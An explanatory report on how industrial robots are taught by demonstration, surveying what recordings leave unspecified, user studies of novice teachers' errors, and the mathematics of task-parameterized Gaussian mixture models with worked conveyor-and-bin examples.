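# How industrial robotics has handled tasks that demonstrations underspecify

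## What a demonstration leaves open

Programming by demonstration, also called learning from demonstration or imitation learning, means teaching a robot by showing it the task instead of writing code. Calinon writes in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* that the aim is to make programming accessible to novices through a kind of teaching that people already use with one another. In a factory, the learner is usually a robot arm with a gripper or tool, called the end-effector, at its end. The teacher is someone who knows the job better than they know robots.

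Robot programming is expensive, and a line that makes the same product for years recovers the cost, but shorter runs do not. *Robot Programming by Human Demonstration*, Delson's 1994 doctoral thesis at MIT, observed that the difficulty of programming often limited automation more than the machine's physical abilities did. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) describes a similar problem thirty years later, as manufacturers move from mass production to small batches of varied products and each change requires more work by someone who knows robot languages and kinematics. *Towards learning from demonstration for industrial assembly* (Hernandez Moreno, 2024) also cites labour shortages as a motive for learning from demonstration, and calls its effective industrial use "an unmet challenge" despite all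 the research on it.

Small firms have the most to gain from teaching robots by demonstration. They traditionally could not afford robots, but cobots, which are cheaper arms designed for use near people, have changed that. Iturrate San Juan points out in *Simplified Robot Programming by Kinesthetic Teaching with Limited Demonstration Data* that such firms often make a few customised products for a short time and then change the whole line. They want a robot that learns from a single demonstration and needs no extra sensors, but both requirements reduce the information available to the robot.

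Engineers can also avoid writing out every movement by defining a score and letting an algorithm find the motion that maximises it. But a score that captures what people want is hard to write, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an optimiser can exploit a badly written one in undesirable ways. Ravichandar and colleagues, in a 2020 survey quoted in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), recommend demonstration for behaviour that someone can show but that is hard both to script and to express as an optimisation problem.

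### Waypoints, replay and demonstration

In one task, metal parts arrive on a conveyor, and a robot must pick up each part and set it in a fixture that holds it still for the next operation.

In waypoint programming, the operator moves the arm to a few poses, records each one and writes instructions that move the arm through them in order. *A Combined Machine Learning Approach for the Engineering of Flexible Assembly Processes* (Barekatain, 2025) illustrates the simplest case with four fixed points, A to D, which are enough as long as every part lies in the same place. When a camera is used to locate parts in varying places, the program has to calculate the other points as offsets from the measured one, and an obstacle in the path requires still more points. This is tedious, but it forces the programmer to decide which points move with the part and which stay fixed.

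Replay records the whole motion and repeats it exactly. Delson describes two versions common in the 1990s. In one, used for spray painting, the programmer held the arm and moved it through the job. In the other, the programmer moved the arm with the buttons on a teach pendant, a hand-held control box. Neither version let the robot adapt, and it repeated every needless movement in the recording on each cycle.

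Learning from demonstration is supposed to produce a suitable motion even when the part lies somewhere new. In Barekatain's example, the teacher demonstrates a single path from one tray to another, approaching the object at a right angle and lifting it high to clear an obstacle. The robot then does both with objects elsewhere in the tray. The example represents the goal fairly, but it assumes that the high lift had a purpose. The path would be the same if the teacher had lifted the object high for no reason.

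A worker usually demonstrates a task to a robot in one of three ways. In kinesthetic teaching, she guides the robot's arm by hand while sensors in its joints record the motion. In teleoperation, she steers the robot from a distance, for example with a joystick. In passive observation, she does the job with her own hands while cameras or motion trackers record her movements.

The choice of demonstration method affects what the recording contains. Barekatain and colleagues recommend hand guiding for motions because it needs only the robot, but find it limiting for tasks that depend on force, because the worker's push on the arm makes the torque readings unreliable. Teleoperation avoids this problem, since nobody touches the arm. It can also isolate one aspect of a task. In one system they cite, some joystick buttons changed only the speed and others only the position. Passive observation suits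 large collections of data, but it needs elaborate sensing and a way to translate human hand movements to the gripper, and it is uncommon in manufacturing.

### Five kinds of omission

Suppose the worker guides the arm to a part on the conveyor, closes the gripper, lifts the part over the rim of the fixture, presses it into place and lets go. The robot records a few seconds of joint angles, with one closing and one opening of the gripper. Five kinds of information are missing from this recording. This report uses that grouping, which does not come from the literature, to compare the cases that follow.

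*Reference* is the object that a motion relates to. In a demonstration, the point where the gripper comes down can be described as a position in space, as the middle of the part, or as a certain distance from the fixture. If the next part stops a little further up the belt, these descriptions give different points, and only the second still leads the gripper to the part. Engineers specify the reference by attaching a coordinate system, or frame, to the part, the fixture or the robot's base and describing the motion in that frame. Replaying the recorded motion is equivalent to always choosing the base.

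*Tolerance* is how far the robot can deviate from the demonstrated path without causing harm. The part can be several centimetres off the path between the belt and the fixture, but at the fixture an error of one millimetre may jam it. A single recording captures the whole path with the same precision, including the tremor of the worker's hand, so it does not show where accuracy matters.

Some things that matter to the task are missing from the data because no sensor measured them. These *unseen quantities* include the force that seats the part and, in other jobs, the speed of a tool. Barekatain and colleagues distinguish motion-based tasks, in which the path carries the key information, from contact-based tasks such as tight insertion, in which the robot must also apply the right force or give way. Unseen quantities can also include what the worker sees or feels, such as a gap closing or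 the part dropping into place. Delson had his demonstrators keep their eyes closed whenever they were adapting to small shifts in the workpiece, because his hand-held teaching gripper measured position and force and could not record what they saw.

*Conditions* determine what to do when a step fails. If the part went in at the first attempt, the recording doesn't show how to retry. Barekatain and colleagues write that software can easily divide plain pick-and-place into steps, since it is a fixed sequence, but does so less reliably for tight insertion, where the robot may have to reposition the part and try again. They advise teaching each step separately, including recovery, and specifying the order by hand.

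*Limits* are things that must never happen, such as the gripper crushing the part or the arm hitting the person loading the belt. The recording contains no examples of them because none happened during the demonstration.

The categories overlap at the edges. A maximum force, for instance, is a limit on an unseen quantity.

### Why more recordings may not help

Repeating the demonstration can resolve the ambiguity if the right things change between repetitions. Suppose the worker gives twenty demonstrations, and each time the part rests against a stop at the end of the conveyor. The part is then always the same distance from the stop, so a rule that sends the gripper to the part and a rule that sends it to that distance from the stop produce the same motion every time. The rules differ only when a part halts short of the stop, which never happens in the demonstrations.

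The point is general. If feature *b* was a fixed function of feature *a* throughout the demonstrations, then every rule based on *b* has a twin based on *a* that fits the data equally well. In terms of probability, the data *D* are equally likely under the two rules *R*₁ and *R*₂, and Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(*R*₁ | *D*) / P(*R*₂ | *D*) = P(*R*₁) / P(*R*₂).

If competing rules fit the demonstrations equally well, twenty demonstrations leave the odds between them unchanged, and so would a thousand more of the same sort. Real recordings are noisy, and small accidental differences may shift the odds slightly, though not necessarily towards the right rule. Choosing between the rules therefore requires an assumption in the model, a person's decision, or a test.

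Most learning methods rely on an assumption about what matters in a task. *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, a handbook chapter by Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), describes a common one, which is that whatever stays the same when a skill is demonstrated several times under slightly different conditions is essential. This is sensible, and the task-parameterized models discussed later build on it. But a feature can stay the same either because the worker took care over it or because nothing ever disturbed it, as with the distance to the stop. Engineers also make assumptions before any learning starts, since, as Billard and colleagues note, choosing the variables that describe a movement partly determines what is treated as important.

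Variation in demonstrations also needs interpreting. Delson contrasts his approach with that of Liu and Asada, who in 1992 used demonstrations to automate deburring, the removal of rough edges from metal. When a worker's actions varied without any measured cause, they assumed that she was responding to something their sensors had missed, and they discarded the variation. Delson had ruled out unmeasured senses, so he treated unexplained variation as harmless inconsistency and used its size to estimate how much accuracy the task needed. He counted variation that followed a detectable shift in the workpiece as adaptation, which the robot should copy. The researchers could not have determined from the data alone whether to discard unexplained variation or use it.

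Asking a person is an old solution. Billard and colleagues describe early systems that asked the teacher when a new situation was ambiguous. A 1996 paper by Friedrich, Münch and colleagues is titled *Robot Programming by Demonstration (RPD): Supporting the Induction by Human Interaction*.

One can also test the robot by placing a part short of the stop and watching where the gripper goes, but someone has to think of that case and know the right outcome. Billard and colleagues report a robot that had learned to place a cylinder in a box but failed when a large obstacle stood in the way. It then found a new route by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. To set such a score, someone must first decide that reaching the box matters more than following the original path.

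### Why successful demonstrations hide the limits

Limits are harder still to infer, because even varied demonstrations may reveal little about them. A careful worker stays well within the limits, so ten successful demonstrations show some places where the robot may go, but not how much further it could go before something broke. Failures would be more informative. Billard and colleagues consider bad examples useful because a learner can rule them out, but few workers will crush good parts to supply them.

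Delson's thesis is unusually exact about what successful demonstrations can establish. He considered motion in a plane among stationary obstacles. If all the demonstrations pass each obstacle on the same side, the region between their paths contains no obstacle. A robot that stays in this region cannot collide, and it can take a shorter path than any of the human ones. Delson states that staying inside the region is sufficient for success but not necessary, since good routes may exist outside it. He similarly capped force at the largest force in the demonstrations, which avoids damage but does not reveal how much force the part could bear.

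The guarantee covers the part and the gripper but not the rest of the arm. In the contact tasks that Delson analysed, the part was a sphere, so its rotation made no difference. On the conveyor job, keeping to the demonstrated region would protect the rim of the fixture, but not a person who was absent during the teaching and walks up to the belt the next day.

### From "what to imitate" to "what to demonstrate"

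Factory robotics ran into these problems before they had a standard name. Billard and colleagues date manufacturing interest in programming by demonstration to the start of the 1980s, when researchers divided recordings into key points and simple actions, then turned these into "if-then" rules with relations such as "close-to". Engineers had to define "close" numerically in advance. Billard and colleagues also report that Münch and colleagues were already asking in a 1994 paper how to generalise a task, how to evaluate the robot's attempt and what role the user should play.

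The phrase "what to imitate" comes from research on robots that learn socially, which drew on the study of animals and children. Breazeal and Scassellati posed four questions in *Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, a book chapter from around 2000. One was "How does the robot know what to imitate?" The others were when to imitate, how to turn an observed action into a movement of the robot's own body, and how to recognise success.

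Breazeal and Scassellati give the example of a man opening a glass jar in front of a robot. He grips the lid and begins to unscrew it, pauses to wipe his brow, glances at the robot and carries on. The twisting is part of the task and the glance is part of the teaching, but wiping his brow is part of neither. It is just as unclear what counts as success, since the robot might turn the lid and leave it on the jar, pull it off without twisting, or smash the glass. They proposed that the robot use cues from the teacher, who naturally looks at the important object while working and smiles or frowns at the robot's attempts.

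In their 2002 review *Robots that imitate humans*, Breazeal and Scassellati concentrated on what to imitate and how to map it onto the robot's own actions. In 2008, Billard and colleagues listed four questions, what, how, when and who to imitate, citing Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2000) and Nehaniv (2003), and remarked that hardly anyone had explored the last two. Those two are mostly settled on a production line. The question of what to imitate has lasted, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) includes it among its basic questions because recorded data often contain redundant information.

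The jar scene contains too much information, so the robot has to select what is relevant. Factory demonstrations can also lack information the robot needs, such as force measurements or examples of a retry, and the robot can't recover it by selecting from what was recorded.

The roadmap by Barekatain, Habibi and Voos is useful here because it addresses this question before practitioners record a demonstration. It asks them what to demonstrate, how to demonstrate, how to learn and how to refine. To settle what to demonstrate, the practitioner decides whether to show the task whole or in steps, and whether success depends on motion alone or also on contact. The practitioner also identifies any special circumstances, such as a human collaborator, a second arm, points that the path must pass through, or variations in the objects and the workspace.

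An engineer following this advice for the conveyor job would probably teach reaching, carrying and inserting separately, and add a recovery for a jammed part. She would treat the insertion as a contact task and record it by teleoperation. She would also have to check whether the arm can yield to contact, since many industrial arms are stiff and need an external force sensor to do so.

The roadmap deals most directly with conditions and unseen quantities. It does not treat reference as a separate decision at this stage and covers it only in the advice on variation. It covers limits as "operational constraints" and as safety strategies that the teacher must add when a person shares the task. Most of the advice synthesizes published work, although Barekatain has since applied it to an assembly case with an ABB YuMi robot at a production site.

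Barekatain and colleagues present demonstration as a method for people with no knowledge of robotics, but they address their roadmap to practitioners with "moderate expertise". Deciding in advance whether an insertion needs a yielding arm, and which failures the robot should recover from, requires a fair amount of knowledge about both the task and the robot.

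## What people omit when they teach a robot by hand

Most people who have taught robots in user studies lacked that knowledge. Researchers gave them a short introduction, let them teach a robot arm and recorded what went wrong. Some studies only test whether the robot can repeat a demonstration with every object in its original place. Others test it after moving objects, which reveals much more about what the teacher left out.

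### Repeating a single demonstration

In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a Franka Panda arm three jobs on a test board: dropping a peg into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and winding a cable around a fixture. Five had never guided a robot arm by hand. They usually demonstrated each version of each job once by hand guiding, once with a joystick and once with hand gestures. The robot then replayed the 168 recordings more than 600 times in total.

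Replays of hand-guided demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time with the peg, 83% with the probe and 58% with the cable. Joystick demonstrations reached 99% with the peg but did slightly worse on the other two jobs. Most failures came from imprecise manipulation, such as a slipping grip or a misaligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. Some people left out the final placement or wound the cable too few times. Forgotten steps like these fall outside the five kinds of omission, which cover what even a correct demonstration leaves open. The researchers also judged about 4% of the demonstrations unsafe for the board or the robot. These demonstrations lacked a limit that would stop the replayed motion before something broke.

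Nothing moved between teaching and replay, so a recorded path would work equally well whichever object the teacher had in mind as the reference. The study therefore could not detect a wrong reference.

Other errors come from misunderstanding what the robot records. For *User Needs and Design Opportunities in End-User Robot Programming*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2020) watched eight people aged 19 to 57 program a UR5 arm to stack, hang and pour things, using the manufacturer's standard interface. The participants preferred waypoints to continuous recording, but one of them believed that the robot also stored the path between waypoints. Such misunderstandings often led to a failed task or a collision. If someone steers the arm around an obstacle but saves only the end poses, the program again omits a limit, in this case the need to go around the obstacle.

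Two participants forgot to record a path. Most of the continuous recordings contained pauses and needless movements caused by fatigue, and some tired participants were reluctant to correct faulty programs. The interface had no easy way to undo a step or preview the result, so participants often had to start again to correct a mistake.

In factory work, some of the information missing from a demonstration may never pass through the robot's arm. Schäle, Stoelen and Kyrkjebø (2023), in *Programming Fine Manufacturing Tasks on Collaborative Robots*, studied a job in which workers use glue to fill a groove one millimetre wide and deep around a sensor housing. An operator guided a mock glue gun on a Franka arm with one hand and turned the part with the other. At one point the tip slipped out of the groove. This imprecision is visible in the recording but not in the replay, because the groove happened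 to hold the tip in place when the robot repeated the motion.

Schäle and colleagues' gluing demonstration did not include glue flow, which they left for future work. The flow has to match the speed of the gun, since a slower pass at the same flow lays down more glue. Schäle and colleagues also describe an earlier gluing system in which the operator typed in the contact force, because its designers considered that more practical and accurate than demonstrating everything. Their own evidence is one demonstration that they selected as typical, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

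In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) counted teaching errors in a longer job. Sixteen people, 14 of them new to teaching by demonstration, guided a robot arm to move a carton from a box to a shelf. The arm could grip the carton only from above in the box and only from the side at the shelf, so it had to set the carton down on a table in between. Each participant taught the job both in one go and in steps they chose, and could correct the robot as it performed. The table shows the share of trials in which each of five teaching errors occurred. Its last column is an interpretation and does not come from the study.

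| Error while teaching | Whole job at once | In steps | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching other objects | 18.6% | 9.1% | Limit |
| Moving the carton by hand or dropping it | 16.3% | 12.1% | Unseen quantity |
| Passing close to other objects | 14.0% | 3.0% | Tolerance |
| Moving the arm while gripping or releasing | 7.0% | 0% | Imprecision |
| Moving back and forth | 4.7% | 0% | Imprecision |

The robot records only its own pose and the state of its gripper, so if the teacher nudges a carton into position by hand, the nudge is missing from the recording. A path that barely clears a neighbouring object works during teaching but leaves little room for error when the robot repeats it.

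Something went wrong in 76% of the whole-job trials and 54.5% of the stepwise ones, counting gripper faults, which were common in both conditions. Judging from the percentages, there were only 43 whole-job trials and 33 stepwise ones, so the number of close passes fell from six to one. Ten participants scored better when teaching in steps and five scored worse, but the overall difference in score was not significant.

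### When guiding the arm is the difficulty

*Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (Maric, Zoric and colleagues, 2024) compared guiding a robot arm by hand with using a hand-held marker tracked by cameras. The 24 participants, aged 22 to 28, connected dots on a whiteboard with straight lines. Using the marker was on average eight times faster and kept closer to the ideal lines, and participants rated its workload about half as high.

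A force sensor under the whiteboard recorded higher and more erratic forces when people guided the arm, often because the pen lost contact and then touched down again. A robot that copied these forces would also copy the person's struggle with the arm, so adding a sensor does not fully solve the problem of unseen quantities. The marker also has a drawback, since it needs a motion-capture system.

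Steering a robot from a control panel causes a different kind of imprecision. In *Human embodiment creates problems for robot learning by demonstration*, people moved an industrial robot's lowest joint very precisely but had considerable trouble with fine movements of the upper joints. They had to plan each action separately because the robot's movements did not correspond to their own body movements.

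### Measuring what the demonstrations cover

A steadier hand or a better tool would make demonstrations more precise, but it would not make a teacher show the right range of situations. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) introduced two measures of how well teaching prepares a robot for that range. *Teaching efficacy* is the share of required situations that the robot can handle after teaching. *Teaching efficiency* is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If ten demonstrations enable a robot to pick 80 of the 100 plants in a tray, efficacy is 80% and efficiency is 8% per demonstration.

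They also define three teaching failures. An incorrect demonstration does not show the task, for instance because the teacher picks the wrong plant. Undemonstrated states are situations that the robot still cannot handle when the teacher thinks the teaching is done. They call a demonstration ambiguous when it adds almost nothing because it is too similar to an earlier one. The last two failures both reflect too little useful variation between demonstrations, which leaves reference and tolerance unspecified.

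In one study's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone of 20 by 6 centimetres, which the researchers represented with 140 test points. It learned with a task-parameterized Gaussian mixture model (TP-GMM), which describes the demonstrations from several coordinate frames at once. Without feedback, only seven of the 30 people taught the robot reasonably well. People tended to underestimate how many demonstrations it needed.

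The second experiment took place at a horticultural production site, where 36 workers taught a Sawyer arm to pick any of 100 plants from a tray and drop it in a bin. Each taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes each time. The nine who got no feedback during teaching gave only four incorrect demonstrations but 54 ambiguous ones. They knew how to do the job but kept showing the robot much the same part of it.

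In both experiments, the researchers had already specified much of what the motion should be relative to. The plant-picking model, for example, had reference frames for the starting position, the target plant and the bin, and the experimenter entered which plant was the target. The teachers only had to show how the motion changes from place to place, and most still found that hard.

### Why people who know the task vary it too little

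Sena and Howard trace the problem to the teacher's beliefs about what the robot can already do. She infers these from the few attempts she has watched and uses them to decide what to show next. If she overestimates the robot, she stops teaching while gaps remain, and if she underestimates how much it learned from the last demonstration, she gives another like it. She can make either mistake even when she understands the task well. An experienced plant sorter, for example, sees a plant in the corner and one in the middle as the same job, so she has little reason to demonstrate both.

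In two experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (*Showing versus doing*, 2016) found that people act differently when teaching a task than when performing it. But to teach well, they need some idea of what the learner would otherwise get wrong, and habits formed by teaching people may be a poor guide to teaching a statistical model.

*Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) argues that fluent experts leave out the small corrections a robot needs near contact. An expert who lines a part up perfectly every time never shows what to do when it is slightly off. The paper proposes that operators carry the object naturally but slow down near contact, and sometimes approach slightly misaligned and then correct the error.

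The arm can also restrict how much demonstrations vary. One task in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) was flipping a glass, where the best path runs close to the robot's joint limits. Hand-guided paths therefore overlapped heavily, especially those of a single expert. A learner that treats whatever stays constant as essential would mistake this limitation of the arm for a requirement of the task.

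Variation can mislead too, when it comes from inattention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations even though she cares about it. They model the probability of a demonstrated motion *τ* as

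P(*τ*) ∝ exp(Σ *βᵢ* *θᵢ* *φᵢ*(*τ*)),

where *φᵢ* is the value of feature *i* over the motion, *θᵢ* is how much the feature matters to the person and *βᵢ* is how consistently she attended to it. Only the product *βᵢθᵢ* affects the probability. A feature that she neglected (*βᵢ* near zero) therefore looks the same as one that she does not care about (*θᵢ* near zero), and the demonstrations alone cannot separate the two.

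### What reduced the errors

In the maze experiment, Sena and Howard showed people what the robot had learned. After each demonstration, a screen displayed the path the robot would take from every test point, in green if it succeeded and red if it failed. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%, and all the participants came close to full coverage. Sena and Howard also tested adding rules about where to demonstrate next, such as staying within four centimetres of a starting point that already worked and moving towards the largest area of failures. With these rules the median was 14%, which was not significantly higher. Sena and Howard do not mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

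Such a picture was impractical for the plant tray, so the robot performed the task instead. The 36 participants formed four groups of nine:

| What the teacher saw during teaching | Mean efficiency | Incorrect demonstrations | Ambiguous demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 4 | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 0 | 51 | 619 |
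| The robot picking plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 3 | 39 | 485 |
| The robot picking five set plants after each demonstration | 23.5% | 3 | 6 | 827 |

The five set plants were those at the corners and centre of the tray. Repeating the last demonstration helped people notice that they had picked the wrong plant, but it could not show whether the robot could handle a different one. People who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw no test. Someone has to think of the case that exposes the problem, and it helped when the researchers did this in advance.

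With the best feedback, efficiency was 1.7 to 1.8 times as high, an increase of roughly 70 to 75%. Sena and Howard summarise these gains as an improvement of about 169 to 180%, but those figures are ratios.

Stopping early also raises measured efficiency. Watching five attempts took about two minutes, which used up much of a 15-minute session. If the totals in the table's last column cover all 27 sessions in each group, the most efficient group, who saw the five set plants, left about 31% of plant positions unlearned, compared with 18% for those who saw nothing. Each demonstration taught the robot more, but the robot may have ended up less capable. A grower who needs the whole tray picked would care more about coverage and would probably have to allow more time.

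Telling people what their demonstrations neglected can help even when showing them what the robot has learned does not. Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a Franka arm carrying a mug. Before each condition, they reminded participants of four aims: to keep the mug upright, to keep it low over the table, to keep the arm away from the laptop, and to keep it away from people. The robot started with demonstrations that had neglected one of these aims, then requested three more. When it gave no guidance, the new demonstrations made the learned reward, its score for good behaviour, slightly worse, by 0.018 on a normalised scale. When it first performed what it had learned, the reward worsened by a similar amount, 0.016. When it named the neglected aim, the reward improved by 0.021.

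These differences are statistically clear but small. The gain does not come from the teachers alone, because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, and the learning method gave extra weight to demonstrations that followed an explanation. Still, people who had just heard all four aims did not supply the missing information until someone pointed it out.

Another approach is to train the teacher beforehand. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) guided novices through eight demonstrations using machine teaching, which works out the examples that would best instruct a given learner. Robot learning improved by 89% on the skill the novices practised and by 70% on skills they had not. In a related system, *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), arrows on a screen show the correct action next to the teacher's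 own. The computer must already know the correct action to do this, and for a new product it would not. The 70% figure therefore matters more for a factory, where the training has to carry over to new products.

It is less clear whether explaining the learning method to people would help. *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* (Mehak, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing this on a pilot factory line by telling only some participants how the robot learns, but reports no results.

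### How far the studies represent factory teaching

Apart from the plant sorters, few of these teachers resembled the people who would teach a robot at work. Several studies had 8 to 16 participants, many of them young adults, and most demonstrations lasted about a minute or less. People teaching robots at work would probably tire more than these participants did, because the study tasks were so short, and might be less clumsy because they would have more experience.

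In *Versatile Demonstration Interface*, Hagenow, Kontogiorgos and colleagues (2024) recruited nine participants, including eight from manufacturing who averaged 15 years in the industry. Participants tried a tool that they could detach and use by hand, guide while it was attached to the robot arm, or steer remotely. Six preferred using it by hand, three preferred guiding the arm, and none chose remote control. The study measured participants' opinions but did not assess their demonstrations, so it cannot show whether long experience leads people to omit less.

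## Inferring what matters from variation: task-parameterized models

The robot in Sena and Howard's maze learned with a task-parameterized Gaussian mixture model (TP-GMM). The less the teacher's motion varies between demonstrations at a given point in the task, the more closely the robot copies it. The model also represents her motion relative to several possible references, such as a part and the bin it goes into, and gives the most weight to the reference relative to which the motion varies least. If the demonstrations vary in the right way, the model can infer the reference and the tolerance without anyone stating them.

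Inferring what matters from variation predates task-parameterized models. In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007) moved a small robot's arms through three tasks, four to seven times each. In one task, the robot picked up a bucket and carried it to a fixed spot. Across demonstrations, the distance between its hands and the bucket hardly varied during the grip, and the position of its hands hardly varied at the end. The researchers weighted each variable by the inverse of its covariance, so the robot prioritized staying with the bucket during the grip and reaching the destination at the end, although nobody had programmed either goal.

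Calinon (2016), in *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*, applies the same reasoning to any set of frames.

### From several demonstrations to one motion

Someone chooses the candidate frames before learning starts. In Calinon's *Robot Learning with Task-Parameterized Generative Models*, the experimenter does this. *The Art of Imitation* (2024), which uses the model to teach long tasks from few demonstrations, attaches frames to the relevant objects and sometimes to the robot and the workspace. Some frames may be redundant or irrelevant, and Huang, Silvério and colleagues address this problem in *Generalized Task-Parameterized Skill Learning* (2017).

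The first step is to describe every demonstration from every frame. Frame *j* has an origin *bⱼ* and a matrix *Aⱼ* that gives its orientation. If *xₜ* is the gripper's position at moment *t* in the robot's own coordinates, its position relative to frame *j* is

*xₜⱼ* = *Aⱼ*⁻¹(*xₜ* − *bⱼ*).

Subtracting *bⱼ* moves the origin to the object, and multiplying by the inverse matrix *Aⱼ*⁻¹ rotates the axes to match the object's orientation. With three frames, each demonstration yields three descriptions of the same motion.

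The second step summarises these descriptions with *K* Gaussians, each covering roughly one stage of the task, such as approaching or grasping. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a covariance matrix, which describes how far the data spread in each direction. Gaussian *i* has a separate centre *μᵢⱼ* and covariance *Cᵢⱼ* in each frame *j*, but only one weight *πᵢ*, its share of the data.

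An algorithm called expectation-maximization fits all the frames together. It starts from a rough guess, for instance by cutting the motion into equal lengths of time, and computes how much of each recorded point belongs to each Gaussian:

*hₜᵢ* = *πᵢ* ∏ⱼ N(*xₜⱼ*; *μᵢⱼ*, *Cᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ *πₖ* ∏ⱼ N(*xₜⱼ*; *μₖⱼ*, *Cₖⱼ*).

N(*x*; *μ*, *C*) is the density at *x* of a Gaussian with centre *μ* and covariance *C*, ∏ⱼ multiplies over the frames and Σₖ adds over the Gaussians. The multiplication assigns a point to the same stage in every frame, so the "grasp" Gaussian describes the same moments whether the frame is on the part or on the bin. The algorithm then recalculates each centre and covariance from the points, weighted by *hₜᵢ*, and repeats both calculations until the values settle. Calinon reports that this takes one to three seconds on a laptop for ten demonstrations and three frames.

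A few demonstrations can agree so closely by chance that their variance in one frame is near zero, which would give that frame almost unlimited weight. To prevent this, the tutorial describes setting a minimum variance or adding a small constant to every variance.

The third step takes place when the robot has to act. A camera or some other sensor supplies the frames' present positions and orientations, the task parameters, and each Gaussian moves with its frame:

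*mᵢⱼ* = *Aⱼ* *μᵢⱼ* + *bⱼ* and *Sᵢⱼ* = *Aⱼ* *Cᵢⱼ* *Aⱼ*ᵀ,

where *Aⱼ* and *bⱼ* now have their new values and *Aⱼ*ᵀ is the transpose of *Aⱼ*. The results *mᵢⱼ* and *Sᵢⱼ* are the centre and covariance of Gaussian *i* in the robot's coordinates, according to frame *j*.

The frames now give different predictions for the same stage. The fourth step multiplies their Gaussians, which produces a single Gaussian with covariance *Sᵢ* and centre *mᵢ*:

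*Sᵢ* = (Σⱼ *Sᵢⱼ*⁻¹)⁻¹ and *mᵢ* = *Sᵢ* Σⱼ *Sᵢⱼ*⁻¹ *mᵢⱼ*.

The inverse covariance *Sᵢⱼ*⁻¹ is the frame's precision, so *mᵢ* is the precision-weighted average of the frames' predictions. Because precision is a matrix, a frame can have a large weight in one direction and almost none in another. *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation* (2019) attributes the model's ability to handle new situations to the third and fourth steps together.

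The fifth step turns the *K* Gaussians into a smooth path. In Gaussian mixture regression, each Gaussian includes time as an extra dimension, which the frames leave unchanged. At each instant, the algorithm averages the positions that the Gaussians predict, weighting each by how well its Gaussian fits that instant. People demonstrate at uneven speeds, so the recordings often have to be aligned in time first. An alternative adds velocity and acceleration to the data instead of time. It needs no alignment and works with partial demonstrations, but it requires estimating Gaussians with more dimensions. Reproduction usually takes less than a millisecond, so the robot can adjust while an object is still moving.

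The covariance can also determine how firmly the robot keeps to its path. Calinon taught a two-armed Baxter robot to hold a cup level with one hand and a sugar cube above the cup with the other. When someone pushed the arms, the robot gave way in directions that did not disturb the task. *VIDP* (2026) applies the same principle to a neural network. It converts a TP-GMM's variances into stiffness values, from which the network learns to predict both the motion and how far the arm should yield.

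### A part and a bin

An example in one dimension shows what the weighting does. A worker teaches a robot to take a part from a conveyor and drop it in a bin at 0 cm. In three demonstrations the part is at 40, 50 and 60 cm, and she closes the gripper at 39, 51 and 60 cm. The model has one frame on the bin and one on the part, and it represents the grasp with a single Gaussian.

| | First | Second | Third | Mean | Variance |
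|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp relative to the bin (cm) | 39 | 51 | 60 | 50 | 74 |
| Grasp relative to the part (cm) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is (11² + 1² + 10²)/3 = 74 for the bin and (1² + 1² + 0²)/3 = 0.67 for the part.

Now a part arrives at 80 cm. The bin frame predicts a grasp at 50 cm, its average in the demonstrations, and the part frame predicts 80 cm. Weighting each prediction by its precision gives

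(50/74 + 80/0.67) / (1/74 + 1/0.67) = 79.7 cm.

The part's coordinate frame has 99% of the weight, so the robot reaches within 3 mm of a part placed 20 cm beyond any position in the demonstrations.

The weights reverse when the robot releases the part. Suppose the worker released the part at 1, −1 and 0 cm. The variance is 0.67 relative to the bin and 74 relative to where the part started, so a part picked up at 80 cm would be released about 0.3 cm from the bin's centre. The reference changes from the part to the bin between the two stages without anyone writing a rule for it.

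Now suppose a stop on the conveyor holds the part at 50 cm in all three demonstrations, and the worker grasps at 49, 51 and 50 cm. The variance relative to the part is 0.67, as before, but the variance relative to the bin is now the same. When a part arrives at 80 cm, the prediction relative to the part (80 cm) and the prediction relative to the bin (50 cm) count equally, so the robot reaches for (50 + 80)/2 = 65 cm and misses the part.

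This is the same ambiguity as with the conveyor stop, but TP-GMM handles it unhelpfully by averaging 50 cm and 80 cm. The average is wrong whichever frame is the right reference, whereas choosing one of the two values at random would succeed half the time.

The combined covariance *Sᵢ* also doesn't show that the frames disagree, because its formula includes their covariances but not the distance between their predictions. In this example the predictions are 30 cm apart, yet the combined variance is 0.33, half the 0.66 of the successful example. If the robot sets its stiffness from this variance, its controller will put about twice as much weight on holding the gripper at an empty spot as it put on holding it at the part in the successful example.

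An engineer could add a check on the distance between the predictions. The variances imply a typical difference of a little over 1 cm, so a gap of 30 cm is about 26 standard deviations. In the successful example, the same gap is only 3.5 standard deviations because the bin frame's prediction had a high variance. The check would show that the frames conflict, but not which one is right.

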